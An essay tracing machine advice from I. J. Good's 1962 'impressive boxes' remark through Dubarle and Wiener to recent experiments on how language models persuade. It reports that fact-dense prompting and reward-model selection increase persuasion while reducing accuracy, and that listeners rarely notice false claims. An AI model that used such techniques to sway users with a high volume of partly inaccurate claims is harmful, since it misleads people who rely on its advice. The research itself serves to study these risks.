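# Machine advice on politics and economics: why people accept it when it is well presented, and what can go wrong

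## Good's 1962 proposal: machines that advise on politics and economics

A machine adviser is a computer system that recommends a course of action but leaves the formal decision to a person or public body. The advice may concern a vote, a tax, a household's savings or a country's budget. Chatbots now give such advice to anyone who types a question. The idea goes back to the first years of electronic computing, when mathematicians and philosophers were asking whether a machine might help run an economy or a state.

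In 1962 the British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, suggested in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* that intelligent machines could give useful political and economic advice, which would take effect if it was sensible and impressively presented. The remark takes up only a few lines of an essay a few pages long, published in *The Scientist Speculates*, an anthology of "partly baked ideas" that Good edited. It contains several conditions that are easy to confuse.

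### The passage

Good thinks the main problem is to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Anyone who managed that could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby, at many times the expense, and a small further increase in cost would reach "the baby Newton and better". People would then educate the machine, teach it how it is made and ask it to design a larger and far more economical successor. Good expects an "explosive" development in science to follow, meaning progress far faster than any science has seen. He foresees medicine advancing rapidly from month to month, with human researchers perhaps reduced to a supporting role.

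At this stage, Good suggests, the machines could give useful political and economic advice if properly "motivated". This advice would be needed partly to deal with problems the machines themselves would cause. They would bring overpopulation by eliminating disease, and they would design low-grade robots so efficient that people would lose their jobs. Others also worried about unemployment. In the next essay in the anthology, Oliver Selfridge proposes, apparently half in jest, paying the unemployed so well that people would give up half their pay to have a job. Two years later Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), wrote in the preface to *God & Golem, Inc.* that unemployment from automation was "no longer conjectural".

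Good concludes that if the suggestions were sensible, and if they were "clothed in impressive status-acquiring boxes", "we should at last have an effective ...". The Latin phrase means "god from the machine". In ancient theatre, a crane lowered an actor playing a god onto the stage to settle a plot that the human characters could not. Critics have long used the phrase for a contrived ending, so Good's pun has an unfavourable sense as well as a literal one. The advice would come from an actual machine, but it would owe part of its authority to the box.

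Good does not explain why the suggestions need a box. The likeliest reading is that he thought sense alone seldom gets a policy adopted.

The rest of the essay is also half-serious. The machines would communicate directly, without the delay that speech causes in a human committee, until it became a matter of definition whether there was one machine or several. Good thinks there should eventually be a single oracle controlled by the United Nations, since rival machines might come into conflict. If America and Russia built the first two, they could hold a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and the machines would presumably decide to connect themselves into one. Good calls this a possible route to world government and adds the slogan "Oracles of the world unite!" His guess for the date, "for what it is worth", is 1978.

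Good also says he may be wrong. Machines might turn out to be merely "fantastically useful" for retrieving information, and able to translate and to write music and poetry at great speed, though most of their work would look uninspired beside that of gifted people. He thinks it "odds on" that machines will not be limited in this way. Despite his jokes, he presents the prospect as a hope, and in 1962 he does not warn that people might believe a machine that gives bad advice.

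### Motive, sense and form

Good's prospect depends on proper motivation, on sensible suggestions and on an impressive form, and any of these can fail while the others hold.

Motivation is a property of the machine. Good expects the objection that machines cannot have motives because they feel neither pleasure nor pain. He replies that homing missiles behave as if they had motives, and that machines might feel pleasure and pain after all. He leaves open what the proper motives would be and who would choose them. A well-motivated machine could still give bad advice if it lacked information or reasoned poorly, while a badly motivated one could give good advice as long as its aims happened to agree with those of the people it advised.

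The sense of a suggestion is what we would now call the quality of advice, meaning how well it would serve the recipient's aims if the recipient followed it. Quality therefore depends on the effects of following the advice, which in politics and economics can take years to appear and may never become clear.

The box is an early image of presentation, which is everything about advice that can change while its quality stays the same. This includes length, wording, the number of claims, the explanation, the manner and the signs of status. Suppose a ministry receives two versions of a recommendation to cut a tariff by half. The first is a single line. The second has forty pages of charts, a confident summary and the name of a famous institute. Cutting the tariff would have the same consequences in both cases. Presentation can help a bad recommendation get accepted, but it need not mislead, since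 a clear explanation may let a reader find the mistake.

There is a real case for wanting the box. Sound advice is useless if nobody follows it, and most people cannot work through the reasoning behind an economic forecast. They rely on doctors and engineers in the same way, and mostly benefit. If machines reliably gave better advice than the alternatives, presenting it impressively would help turn it into good policy sooner.

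The argument depends on that "if". Good describes sensible advice in an impressive form, but his proviso also allows foolish advice in an impressive form to be just as "effective", in the sense that people act on it. When advice is poorly presented, people tend not to act on it, so sensible advice is wasted and foolish advice does little harm. A machine that never got beyond an immense memory and a modest intelligence, a limit Good thought unlikely, might well produce foolish advice in an impressive form.

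In a note drawing on his 1959 paper, Good says people would tend to credit a machine with a "judgement" when its designers and programmers did not fully understand how it had reached its decision. He expects such judgements to arise from reinforcement, a training method that strengthens some of a machine's responses and weakens others. Because the machine's makers cannot fully explain such a judgement, a minister who receives it has to go by the machine's past record, an independent test, or how the advice looks. Good does not draw this conclusion himself.

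### The governing machine: Dubarle and Wiener

Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar and philosopher trained in logic, had already raised the worry that Good left out. He did so in a review of Wiener's book *Cybernetics*, published in the newspaper *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948, about two months after the book came out. In *La machine à gouverner*, a study of the review and its setting, Triclot (2010) points out that almost no real computers existed anywhere at the time, and certainly none in France.

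Dubarle imagined a machine that would collect information on production and the market and then work out the most probable course of events. He extended the idea to a *machine à gouverner*, a governing machine, which would cover the whole system of political decisions. It might one day make up for the evident inadequacy of politicians and their institutions, "for good or ill, who knows?" English readers know the passage from Wiener's translation, which omits the economic phenomena that Dubarle named beside movements of opinion in the French original, reprinted in Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021). Wiener also writes of quantities that can be measured, where the French machine takes account of the measures that can be taken at a given moment, which Triclot understands as the effects of policy. Dubarle's machine was thus closer to Good's economic and political adviser than it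 appears in English.

Dubarle based his argument on game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. He treated government as a game with many players and incomplete rules. He thought a state with the machine would be the best-informed player in every part of the game. Without using any force from outside the game, it could leave everyone else a choice between near-immediate ruin and co-operation with the plan.

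He thought the instability of prediction held the machine back. People react to results, and their reactions change the rules under which the machine made its forecast. His example was the failure of the Gallup poll in the American presidential election a few weeks earlier. He thought predictions could be stable only if the mass of players stayed unaware enough for informed players to exploit them, or if the players had enough goodwill to leave their decisions to one or a few privileged leaders of the game.

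Deference means accepting a recommendation because of who or what gave it, without judging the reasons for it. Leaving decisions to privileged leaders is one form of it. Good's box would produce deference to a machine, and he relies on that deference to make good advice effective. Dubarle thought deference would make forecasts come true. If he was right, a governing machine could build up an excellent record of prediction because people did what it predicted, and the record would be poor evidence that its plans served them. He feared a world state in which the "statistical happiness of the masses" required deliberate injustice. His alarm had faded by September 1950, when, as Triclot recounts, he wrote in the review *Esprit* that the means for scientific government had hardly begun to exist and that there was time to think about it.

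In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954), Wiener quoted the review at length but saw a different danger. He feared that one person or group would use governing machines to increase their control over everyone else, or that political leaders would adopt techniques as narrow and indifferent to human possibility as if a machine had conceived them. He did not fear the machine itself as a ruler, because he thought it was far too crude to act on purposes of its own. He thought that groups of people on both sides of the Cold War were already making policy by mechanical methods, although no single machine was making it for them.

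Wiener also worried about the people who receive the advice. Americans, he wrote, had plenty of "know-how" but little "know-what", his word for the ability to settle what one's purposes are. He feared they would therefore accept a machine's decisions for their superior skill, without asking much about the motives and principles behind them. He compared a machine that cannot learn to the talisman in "The Monkey's Paw", because it does exactly what people ask. In that story, a father wishes for money and receives it as compensation for his son's death at the factory. Wiener compared a machine that can learn to the genie in the bottle, because nothing obliges it to decide as its users would have. He extended the warning to bureaus, armies and corporations, which also take decisions away from people.

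Wiener's remedy was to examine the laws of a machine's action before letting it decide anything about human conduct, and to know fully that it would act on acceptable principles. Nobody could fully meet this demand for a machine that makes "judgements" in the sense of Good's note, because its makers do not fully understand its logic. Anyone who wants advice from such a machine has to use a weaker test or none.

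### The case Good left open

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good's later and much better-known paper about such machines, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. Most of its headings concern memory, meaning and brain-like networks, and none mentions politics or advice. James Barrat reports in his book *Our Final Invention*, in lines quoted on a Roanoke College course page, that late in life Good came to think "survival" should read "extinction", and that international competition would make it impossible to stop machines from taking over. That fear concerns machines that no longer need anyone's consent, which is a different problem from people freely accepting advice they should not have accepted.

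This leaves open how often advice is impressive without being sensible, and what happens when it is. Nobody could test this in 1962, but researchers can now, because language models give political and economic advice in ordinary words and experimenters can vary how the advice looks.

A language model is a system that engineers train to produce text. In training, the model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next word or part of a word. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the one that actually came next. Repeating this over an enormous amount of text produces a system that can continue almost any text fluently. The model learns many facts along the way because they help with prediction, but training rewards likely continuations without checking whether they are true.

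The prompt is the text that the model receives and continues. It contains the user's question, often preceded by instructions from a company or researcher, such as to argue for one side or keep answers short. Good asked whether people would ever program computers "by means of ordinary typed language", and writing a prompt comes close to that.

Post-training is the later training that turns a language model into an assistant with particular behaviour. Developers commonly train the model to imitate examples of good answers, then collect ratings of its own answers and adjust it to give highly rated kinds of answer more often. Good expected something loosely similar. He thought training a brain-like machine would resemble bringing up a baby, first with demonstration and reinforcement, then with talk and reinforcement.

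Researchers run randomised experiments to find out whether a feature of advice changes minds. They assign participants to groups at random, and one group, the control group, does not receive the treatment being tested. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in their politics, education and other traits, including those nobody measured. If the groups then differ by more than luck would explain, the treatment caused the difference. In a hypothetical experiment, a thousand people rate their agreement with a cap on rents from 0 to 100, half of them after talking to a chatbot that argues for it. If that half averages 58 and the control group averages 50, the conversation moved opinion by 8 points. This figure measures acceptance of the advice. The researchers would need other methods to judge its quality, including whether a rent cap would serve those people.

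## How the amount of information in an answer persuades

Two large sets of British experiments suggest that the number of factual statements in an answer affects how persuasive it is more than most other features of its presentation do. The researchers counted fact-checkable claims, meaning statements, true or false, that someone could check against evidence. They would count "Rents rose by 8 per cent last year" but not "tenants deserve better".

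### Size, training and prompts

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on 707 political positions. They paid adults in the United Kingdom to discuss one of these positions with a model instructed to persuade them of it. The paper counts 76,977 participants across three experiments, but some people took part more than once, so there were 42,357 separate individuals.

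Each person rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with several statements on the issue, exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with the model, and then rated the statements again. People could stop after two rounds and still receive their full fee, but the average conversation lasted seven rounds and nine minutes. The persuasive effect is the average difference in final agreement, in percentage points, between these people and the control group.

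The researchers randomly assigned the model, its post-training, its prompt and its access to personal information. They measured a model's size by the computation used in its initial training. A tenfold increase in computation was associated with an increase of 1.59 points in the persuasive effect. Among commercial models, which differ in post-training as well as size, they found no reliable relation between size and persuasion. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be equal in size, differed by 3.50 points in a direct comparison, more than the 3.19 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computation. They attribute the difference to OpenAI's changes to post-training. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had already reported sharply diminishing returns from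 extra size in an earlier experiment, where a model wrote one message and the reader could not reply.

The team also post-trained models itself, using two methods. One trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, but this had no detectable effect on persuasion. The other trained a separate model, called a reward model, to predict how people will respond to an answer. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and used the one the reward model predicted would change the person's mind most. On openly available models this added 2.32 points to an effect of 7.3. It made a small version of Meta's Llama at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a persuader does not need a large laboratory's budget. Commercial models gained much less, 0.63 points on average.

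Personalisation had less effect than its reputation suggests. Some models received the participant's initial opinion and their reasons for it, and some also received details such as age, education and party. Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points without it, and no method added more than one point.

The choice of prompt had a larger influence. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible had an average effect of 8.34 points. When told to present plenty of facts and evidence, they had an effect of 10.60 points, 27 per cent more. The next best of the eight prompts gained 1.37 points over the basic one. Two techniques with a good record among human campaigners did worse than the basic prompt. These were moral reframing, which ties a position to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the listener's views before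 arguing. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that this result applies to the techniques as language models carried them out. People may respond differently when a human listens to them or tells them a story.

The team then used GPT-4o to count the claims in more than 91,000 conversations. Its counts closely matched those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. Prompts that produced more claims also had larger persuasive effects, and each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. The newer version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation under the information prompt and fewer than 10 under the others. The number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions, and for 75 per cent among commercial models.

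The figure of 0.30 may not reflect the effect of claims alone, because the researchers randomised prompts rather than claims. A prompt that asks for evidence may also change an argument's order, tone or relevance, and any of these could contribute to the effect. Across prompts, the correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The data were compatible with values from 0.09 to 0.99, so the direction of the relationship is much better established than its strength.

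A 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved people 6.9 points, and a discussion with the same model moved them 3.60 points further. A conversation has room for more claims than a short message, so the amount of information may partly explain the difference. The evidence on conversation is mixed, though. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found in two smaller American studies that neither interaction nor tailoring was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* concludes that persuasiveness depends on how the models are used, but that conversation over several turns may have an advantage.

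### More claims and lower accuracy

If all the additional claims were true, the information prompt would make advice both more sensible and more impressive. To check the accuracy of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate 466,769 of them from 0 to 100. Its ratings, too, matched those of professional fact-checkers well. The model's average rating was 77, and 81 per cent of claims scored above 50, the researchers' threshold for calling a claim accurate. That threshold is lenient, since a claim can pass it while being wrong in an important detail.

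Most of the changes that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims was 62 per cent with the information prompt and 78 per cent with other prompts. For GPT-4.5, the information prompt lowered it from 70 to 56 per cent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 per cent in another. Using the reward model to select answers lowered the open models' accuracy by about two percentage points. The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than its predecessor, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 points lower. Training by imitation did not improve persuasion, but it raised accuracy by almost five points.

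The researchers found no sign that inaccurate claims made answers more persuasive once they took the total number of claims into account. Telling one large Llama model to use fabricated information did not increase its persuasive effect either, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The researchers therefore lean towards treating inaccuracy as a by-product of pushing a model to produce more evidence, since it may run out of facts it can state correctly.

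To estimate what a determined campaigner could achieve, the team identified the 500 conversations that its statistical model predicted would be most persuasive. These had an effect of 15.9 points, and 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed. They contained 22.5 claims on average, of which 30 per cent were inaccurate. The average conversation in the study contained 5.6 claims, of which 16 per cent were inaccurate. Listeners in the most persuasive conversations therefore heard roughly sixteen accurate claims and seven inaccurate ones, with no easy way to tell them apart. In an average conversation, listeners heard about five accurate claims and one inaccurate one.

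### Language models against expert persuaders

If more claims make an answer more persuasive, a machine should have an obvious advantage over a person, who has to remember the facts and type them out. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, using four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The 6,923 people targeted for persuasion did not know whether they were writing to a person or a machine. In the first three experiments, they discussed one of ten British policy positions. The models in those experiments included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and were given the information prompt that had worked best in 2025.

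The human persuaders included randomly chosen members of the public, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, debaters from world championships and professional canvassers. The debaters researched their issues in advance, practised with real participants and competed for bonuses of £1,000. The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. They earned £140 an hour and received the issues a week ahead.

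The models were more persuasive than every human group, beating the debaters by 6.0 points and the canvassers by 5.9. No individual human persuader did better than the models. The canvassers were effective by ordinary standards, with an effect of 6.9 points, but the models' effect was nearly twice as large. Most human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, shared values or careful listening than on facts. Their conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, and the models also beat them by 6.0 points.

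In the second experiment, the researchers gave the debaters a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past performance and read what the AI would have written at important moments. The coached debaters still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

The same experiment included language models held to the pace of a human typist. The researchers delayed each reply by about a minute and a half and aimed for an average message of 51 words. The delay was easy to impose, but the models followed instructions about length only loosely. The team therefore corrected the average by setting a new word target every day:

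target for the day = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the average length to reach by the end, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of planned conversations completed. For example, if a model had averaged 61 words over the first fifth of its conversations, its next target would be (51 − 0.2 × 61) / 0.8, or 48.5 words, to make up for the longer messages so far.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before a reply | Effect compared with unrestricted AI |
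|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | less than 1 | – |
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 points lower |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 points lower |
| AI at human length and speed | 55 | 92 | 4.2 points lower |

The restriction erased the models' lead over the coached debaters. The models may have kept some of their lead over debaters without coaching, who had trailed by more, but that comparison comes from a separate experiment. Current models' advantage in this setting therefore seems to depend on how much they can write in the time available, and there is little sign that they have a rhetorical skill the debaters lacked.

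### From more claims to a larger effect

Hackenburg and colleagues propose that models persuade people through the claims they make, and that speed and length let them make more claims in a conversation. Unrestricted models made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and restricted models made about 12.

The restriction lowered listeners' ratings of how informative a model was more than their ratings of how pleasant it was, as expected if claims were what persuaded people. On scales from 0 to 100, ratings of the strength of the arguments and of how much people felt they had learned each fell by about 11.8 points. Ratings of feeling understood and enjoying the conversation fell by little more than half as much. Listeners also rated the restricted models as more human than the unrestricted ones.

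The number of claims also predicted which kinds of persuader did best. The researchers compared averages for 13 groups of conversations, such as those with coached debaters or with a particular model. A line fitted to the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation between these averages (R² = 0.89). Counting only accurate claims reduced this to 75%, so including the inaccurate claims improved the prediction. The number of claims was also a better predictor than the number of words. Once the researchers allowed for the number of claims, they could no longer detect a difference between human and machine persuaders. Confident wording did not explain the models' lead, since they used fewer emphatic words than the people did.

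The R² of 0.89 describes 13 averages, so it does not mean that the number of claims explains 89 per cent of why one person changes their mind and another does not. The restriction also changed length and speed together, along with everything that depends on them. A reader who receives a long reply within a second may have less chance to think of objections than one who waits a minute and a half for a short reply. The experiment shows that restricting output reduces persuasion, but the evidence that this happens because there are fewer claims comes from the ratings and correlations.

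Listeners were poor at detecting inaccurate claims. After each conversation they rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The correlation between this rating and the actual share of inaccurate claims was 0.05, where zero means no relation. Listeners' sense of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

Going from 12 claims to 37 is about 1.6 doublings, and the restricted models were 4.2 points less persuasive, which works out to roughly 2.6 points per doubling. This estimate comes from a single comparison and credits the whole difference to the number of claims. If every doubling adds the same amount, returns diminish, because each doubling takes more claims than the last. The thirteenth claim would add about 0.3 points, close to the figure from the 2025 experiments, and the thirty-eighth only about 0.1. If each of the 25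 additional claims had added 0.3 points, the gap would have been 7.5 points, well above the 4.2 observed.

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations for why the number of claims matters, but they cannot tell from their data which is correct. Each claim might add a little persuasion. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular listener finds convincing. Or people might take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing each one.

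Which of these explanations is right matters for advice. If it is one of the first two, listeners respond to what the claims say, and checking the claims would improve their decisions. If it is the third, the number of claims is a sign of authority separate from the merits of the advice, much like Good's box. An experiment could help distinguish the third explanation from the first two by adding claims that are true but irrelevant to the question. These should increase agreement only if people respond to the number itself.

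### Donations and lasting effects

People can change a rating on a scale without giving anything up, so in the fourth experiment Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and the chance to donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, participants talked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. A control group discussed an unrelated subject with an AI.

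The model raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The model persuaded more people to give something and increased the amount that donors gave. The result weakens the objection that people were telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, though a sum below £1 provides little evidence about larger decisions such as a vote or a pension.

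The experiment also complicates the account based on claims. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, earlier work had found that information-dense conversations changed opinions but did less to produce political action. For the donation test, they gave the model a narrower instruction, to share concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Which information works best may therefore depend on whether the persuader wants agreement or action.

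The effects had largely faded when the researchers contacted participants from all four experiments again in September 2026. Among the 2,782 people who rated their policy opinions again, five to ten months after the conversation, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after the first, and neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave. In the 2025 experiments, a larger share of GPT-4o's effect remained, between 36 and 42 per cent, but that was after only a month.

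The decay of the effect matters less when people act soon after the conversation. A voter who consults a chatbot on the morning of an election, or a minister who reads a briefing an hour before a meeting, decides while most of the effect remains. Someone who asks about politics every week may also renew it each time. Nobody has yet shown whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, and Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future research.

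The setting also limits how far the results apply. Participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to write to a stranger, and their policy conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Few people would give a political campaign that much attention. The platform blocked copying and pasting, and human persuaders could not start typing until their partner had replied, so they may have been slower than a campaigner with prepared answers. The experiments also don't show how the models would compare with people who persuade face to face, or with friends and doctors whom the listener already trusts.

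### From assigned advocacy to requested advice

In both sets of experiments, the researchers told the model which side to argue. By contrast, someone who asks a chatbot whether a rent cap is a good idea has started the conversation, knows they are consulting a machine, and can ask for the opposing case. Nobody has told the model which answer to favour, unless a company or another party has added instructions.

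The findings about readers are the most likely to apply to requested advice, because they don't obviously depend on who chose the side being argued. People felt better informed when they received more claims, and they rarely noticed when the claims were wrong. If the same is true of requested advice, an answer with thirty claims will tend to seem better founded than one with ten, even when the recommendation is the same and the additional claims are unreliable.

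The size of the effect is much less certain to carry over, because the experiments did not measure the effect of balanced answers or the effect on people seeking advice. A balanced answer divides its claims between the two sides, so their effects should partly cancel out. But people who ask for advice often have no firm opinion yet and want to form one, which could make them easier to persuade than survey participants who have just written down their reasons for disagreeing.

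Models became less accurate when researchers pushed them to persuade or to give large amounts of evidence. Someone asking an ordinary question may do neither, so the answer may not lose accuracy. But accuracy could still fall if ordinary post-training favours answers that people find impressive.

Dense answers may also do some good. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that much political advocacy is already selective or misleading, so it is fair to compare these answers with what a person would otherwise have read or heard. Some of the models they tested were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. A reader who gets many correct claims from a model may end up better informed than one who gets a few slogans from a campaign, if they can take in that much information.

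*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment closer to economic advice, in which 2,144 Americans discussed with ChatGPT a misconception they held about economic policy. The conversations corrected the misconceptions, but the effect was 28 per cent weaker when participants had first read a short warning that the model was biased against their party. Since the chatbot was correcting errors, people who heeded the warning kept more of their mistaken beliefs.

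## How people judge machine advice and how much weight they give it

A persuasive effect shows how far advice moved people on average. Whether they moved too far also depends on how good the advice was. Psychologists have a measure for comparing the two when the advice is a number.

### How much weight advice deserves

Weight on advice is the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that the person moves:

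weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an official expects a policy to add 2.0 per cent to output, a machine adviser's estimate is 3.0 per cent, and the official settles on 2.8. The official has moved 0.8 of the 1.0 percentage point between the two estimates, so the weight given to the advice is 0.8. It would be 0 if the official had ignored the advice and 1 if the official had adopted it outright.

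Whether 0.8 is too much depends on how accurate the two estimates tend to be. Assume that both are right on average over many policies and that their errors are unrelated. Variance is the average squared error. If the official gives the machine a weight of w, the variance of the final estimate is

(1 − w)² × own variance + w² × adviser's variance

This is smallest when

w = own variance / (own variance + adviser's variance)

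A weight of 0.8 is therefore right only if the machine's variance is a quarter of the official's, so that its typical error is half as large. If the two are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5. If the machine's typical error is twice the official's, the best weight is 0.2, and an official who still gives it 0.8 will make errors about 1.6 times as large as if they had ignored it. With a weight of 0.8, the advice makes the official less accurate once the machine's typical error is more than about 22 per cent larger than the official's. If the machine's errors lean consistently in one direction, the best weight is even lower, because the square of its bias is added to its variance.

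Overreliance means following advice more than its quality warrants. A high weight in the formula does not by itself prove overreliance, because an excellent adviser deserves a high weight, and an official who gives such an adviser too little weight also loses accuracy.

In practice the official knows neither variance and has to guess the machine's accuracy from its past forecasts, reasoning, confidence or manner. Presentation can change how much weight the official gives the advice by changing that guess. To find out when this happens, researchers keep the recommendation the same and vary what accompanies it. Many of their experiments use questions with two possible answers, so people can't move part of the way towards the advice. Researchers instead count how often people follow the advice or switch to it.

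### Explanations

An explanation should help people decide how much weight to give a machine's advice, because they can compare its reasoning with what they already know. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 320 people. Each made 20 predictions about either whether a person in American census data earned more than a certain income or whether a secondary-school student passed a course. For each case, everyone saw a table of facts and GPT-4o's prediction. One group saw nothing else, while three other groups also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations were similar in length, and participants learned after every answer whether they had been right.

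People followed GPT-4o's predictions more often when they came with a neutral explanation than when they were shown alone, but people's accuracy did not improve. An exploratory analysis suggests this was because the explanations made people more likely to follow wrong predictions, with an increase at least as large as for correct ones. People who saw only the prediction were better at telling correct predictions from wrong ones. GPT-4o was wrong in roughly 24 to 33 per cent of cases.

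Extremely persuasive language did not increase reliance further, and people took longer to decide after reading it. About 30 per cent of participants outperformed the model when they saw the prediction alone or with a neutral explanation, compared with about 23 per cent in the two persuasive groups, though a difference of that size could be due to chance. The results suggest that having a reasonable-looking explanation matters more than how persuasively it is worded.

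Marusich and colleagues cite two similar earlier findings. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people tend to overestimate a model's accuracy when it gives an explanation. Danry and colleagues (2025) found that deceptive explanations changed beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did.

The effect of argument is easiest to see when the recommendation is wrong. In the third of four experiments reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), psychology students at an American university answered two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then received advice. The last piece of advice always contradicted a correct answer about which the student felt very sure, with an average confidence of 95 per cent. Of the students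 who saw a single line stating that the other answer was correct, 17 per cent switched to it. Of those who discussed the question with a language model that argued for the same wrong answer, 42 per cent switched. Since the recommendation was equally bad in both cases, the difference of 25 percentage points comes from presentation.

Longer discussions do not seem to have made the model's answers more persuasive. In the second experiment, students who exchanged more messages with the model were slightly less likely to accept its answer, though they may have kept writing because they were unconvinced.

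### Confident wording

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) examined wording in a quiz of ten two-option questions, in which people earned more for correct answers. Some quiz takers worked alone. Others chatted about each question with a partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned a bonus for successful persuasion. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the partner to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers knew that the partner could be a human or an AI and might not be helpful.

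Participants chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5 per cent of the time and the answer a human argued for 59.9 per cent of the time. Claude also changed their accuracy more than human persuaders did, whether it argued for the right answer or the wrong one. Participants working alone got 70.2 per cent of questions right. They scored 82.4 per cent when Claude argued for the right answer and 55.1 per cent when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders raised accuracy by 7.8 points when they argued for the right answer and lowered it by the same amount when they argued for the wrong one.

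Liu and colleagues looked for the source of Claude's lead by counting types of words in the chats, including hedges, such as "maybe"; boosters, such as "deeply", which mark a high degree; and maximisers, such as "completely" and "totally", which mark the top of a scale. They used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. Claude used more maximisers than the human persuaders, and quiz takers complied more with persuaders who used more of them. Maximisers accounted for about 1.5 points of Claude's 7.6-point lead, and hedges and boosters accounted for none. Claude also wrote about 70 words per question, against 14 for people, but length no longer reliably accounted for part of the lead once the analysis included all the features together.

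There are good reasons to doubt that confident words made Claude more persuasive. The researchers did not randomise the use of these words, and they counted them without considering context. DeepSeek v3, the model in a follow-up study, used even more maximisers than Claude but was no more persuasive than people overall. Hackenburg and colleagues did not find the same pattern in their British policy conversations, where the models used fewer maximisers, boosters and hedges than the human persuaders. Adjusting for all three did not reduce the models' lead in persuasiveness.

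The two results may be compatible. In a factual quiz, "completely certain" suggests that the partner knows the answer, while on a policy question it mostly shows how strongly the partner feels. The second study shows that a machine can be more persuasive than people without sounding more emphatic.

### Manner and personal detail

Companies also adapt how a chatbot talks to each user and what it mentions about the user's life. These changes often occur together, so Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, separated them in an experiment on stock advice. They asked 240 people to rank three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments, a task with no correct answer, then discuss the ranking with GPT-5.4 and rank them again. The companies were real, but participants saw letters instead of names, along with market data and a case for and against investing in each.

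The researchers varied two features of the advice independently. In some conversations, the model matched its tone, punctuation and reply length to the participant's personality. In some, it tied every argument to facts about the participant, such as their job, age, income or values. It used the same evidence and sequence of arguments in every conversation.

Rahman and colleagues adapted the weight on advice to rankings. They measured the distance between two rankings by adding up how many places each company would have to move to turn one into the other. Suppose a participant ranks the companies C, B, A and the model recommends A, B, C. Companies A and C are each two places away, so the distance is 4. If the participant's final ranking is A, C, B, the remaining distance is 2, so the participant has moved halfway to the model's ranking.

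Matching the participant's personality had no reliable effect on rankings, but personal detail raised the share of participants who changed their ranking from 35.0 to 59.2 per cent. It also roughly doubled the odds of a larger move towards the model's ranking. Participants in the personal-detail group said that the model had influenced them more, but they did not rate it as more correct, trustworthy, intelligent or likeable. A company that tracked only these ratings would therefore have missed the change in their decisions.

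Advice can legitimately draw on personal details, since a young person with a steady income can usually take more risk than someone about to retire. In this study, however, the researchers assigned the model's ranking by rotating through all six possible orders, regardless of the participant. The model used the same kinds of personal facts to support whichever order it was assigned, so the advice felt suitable even though those facts had played no part in choosing the ranking.

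The effect is surprising because personalisation added less than half a point in the British political experiments. The type of decision may explain part of the difference, since a person's income and age are more directly relevant to an investment than to most questions of national policy. The instructions were also unusually strict, requiring a personal fact in every reply. Rahman and colleagues found signs that people with less investment experience were easier to persuade, but they had not planned that analysis in advance.

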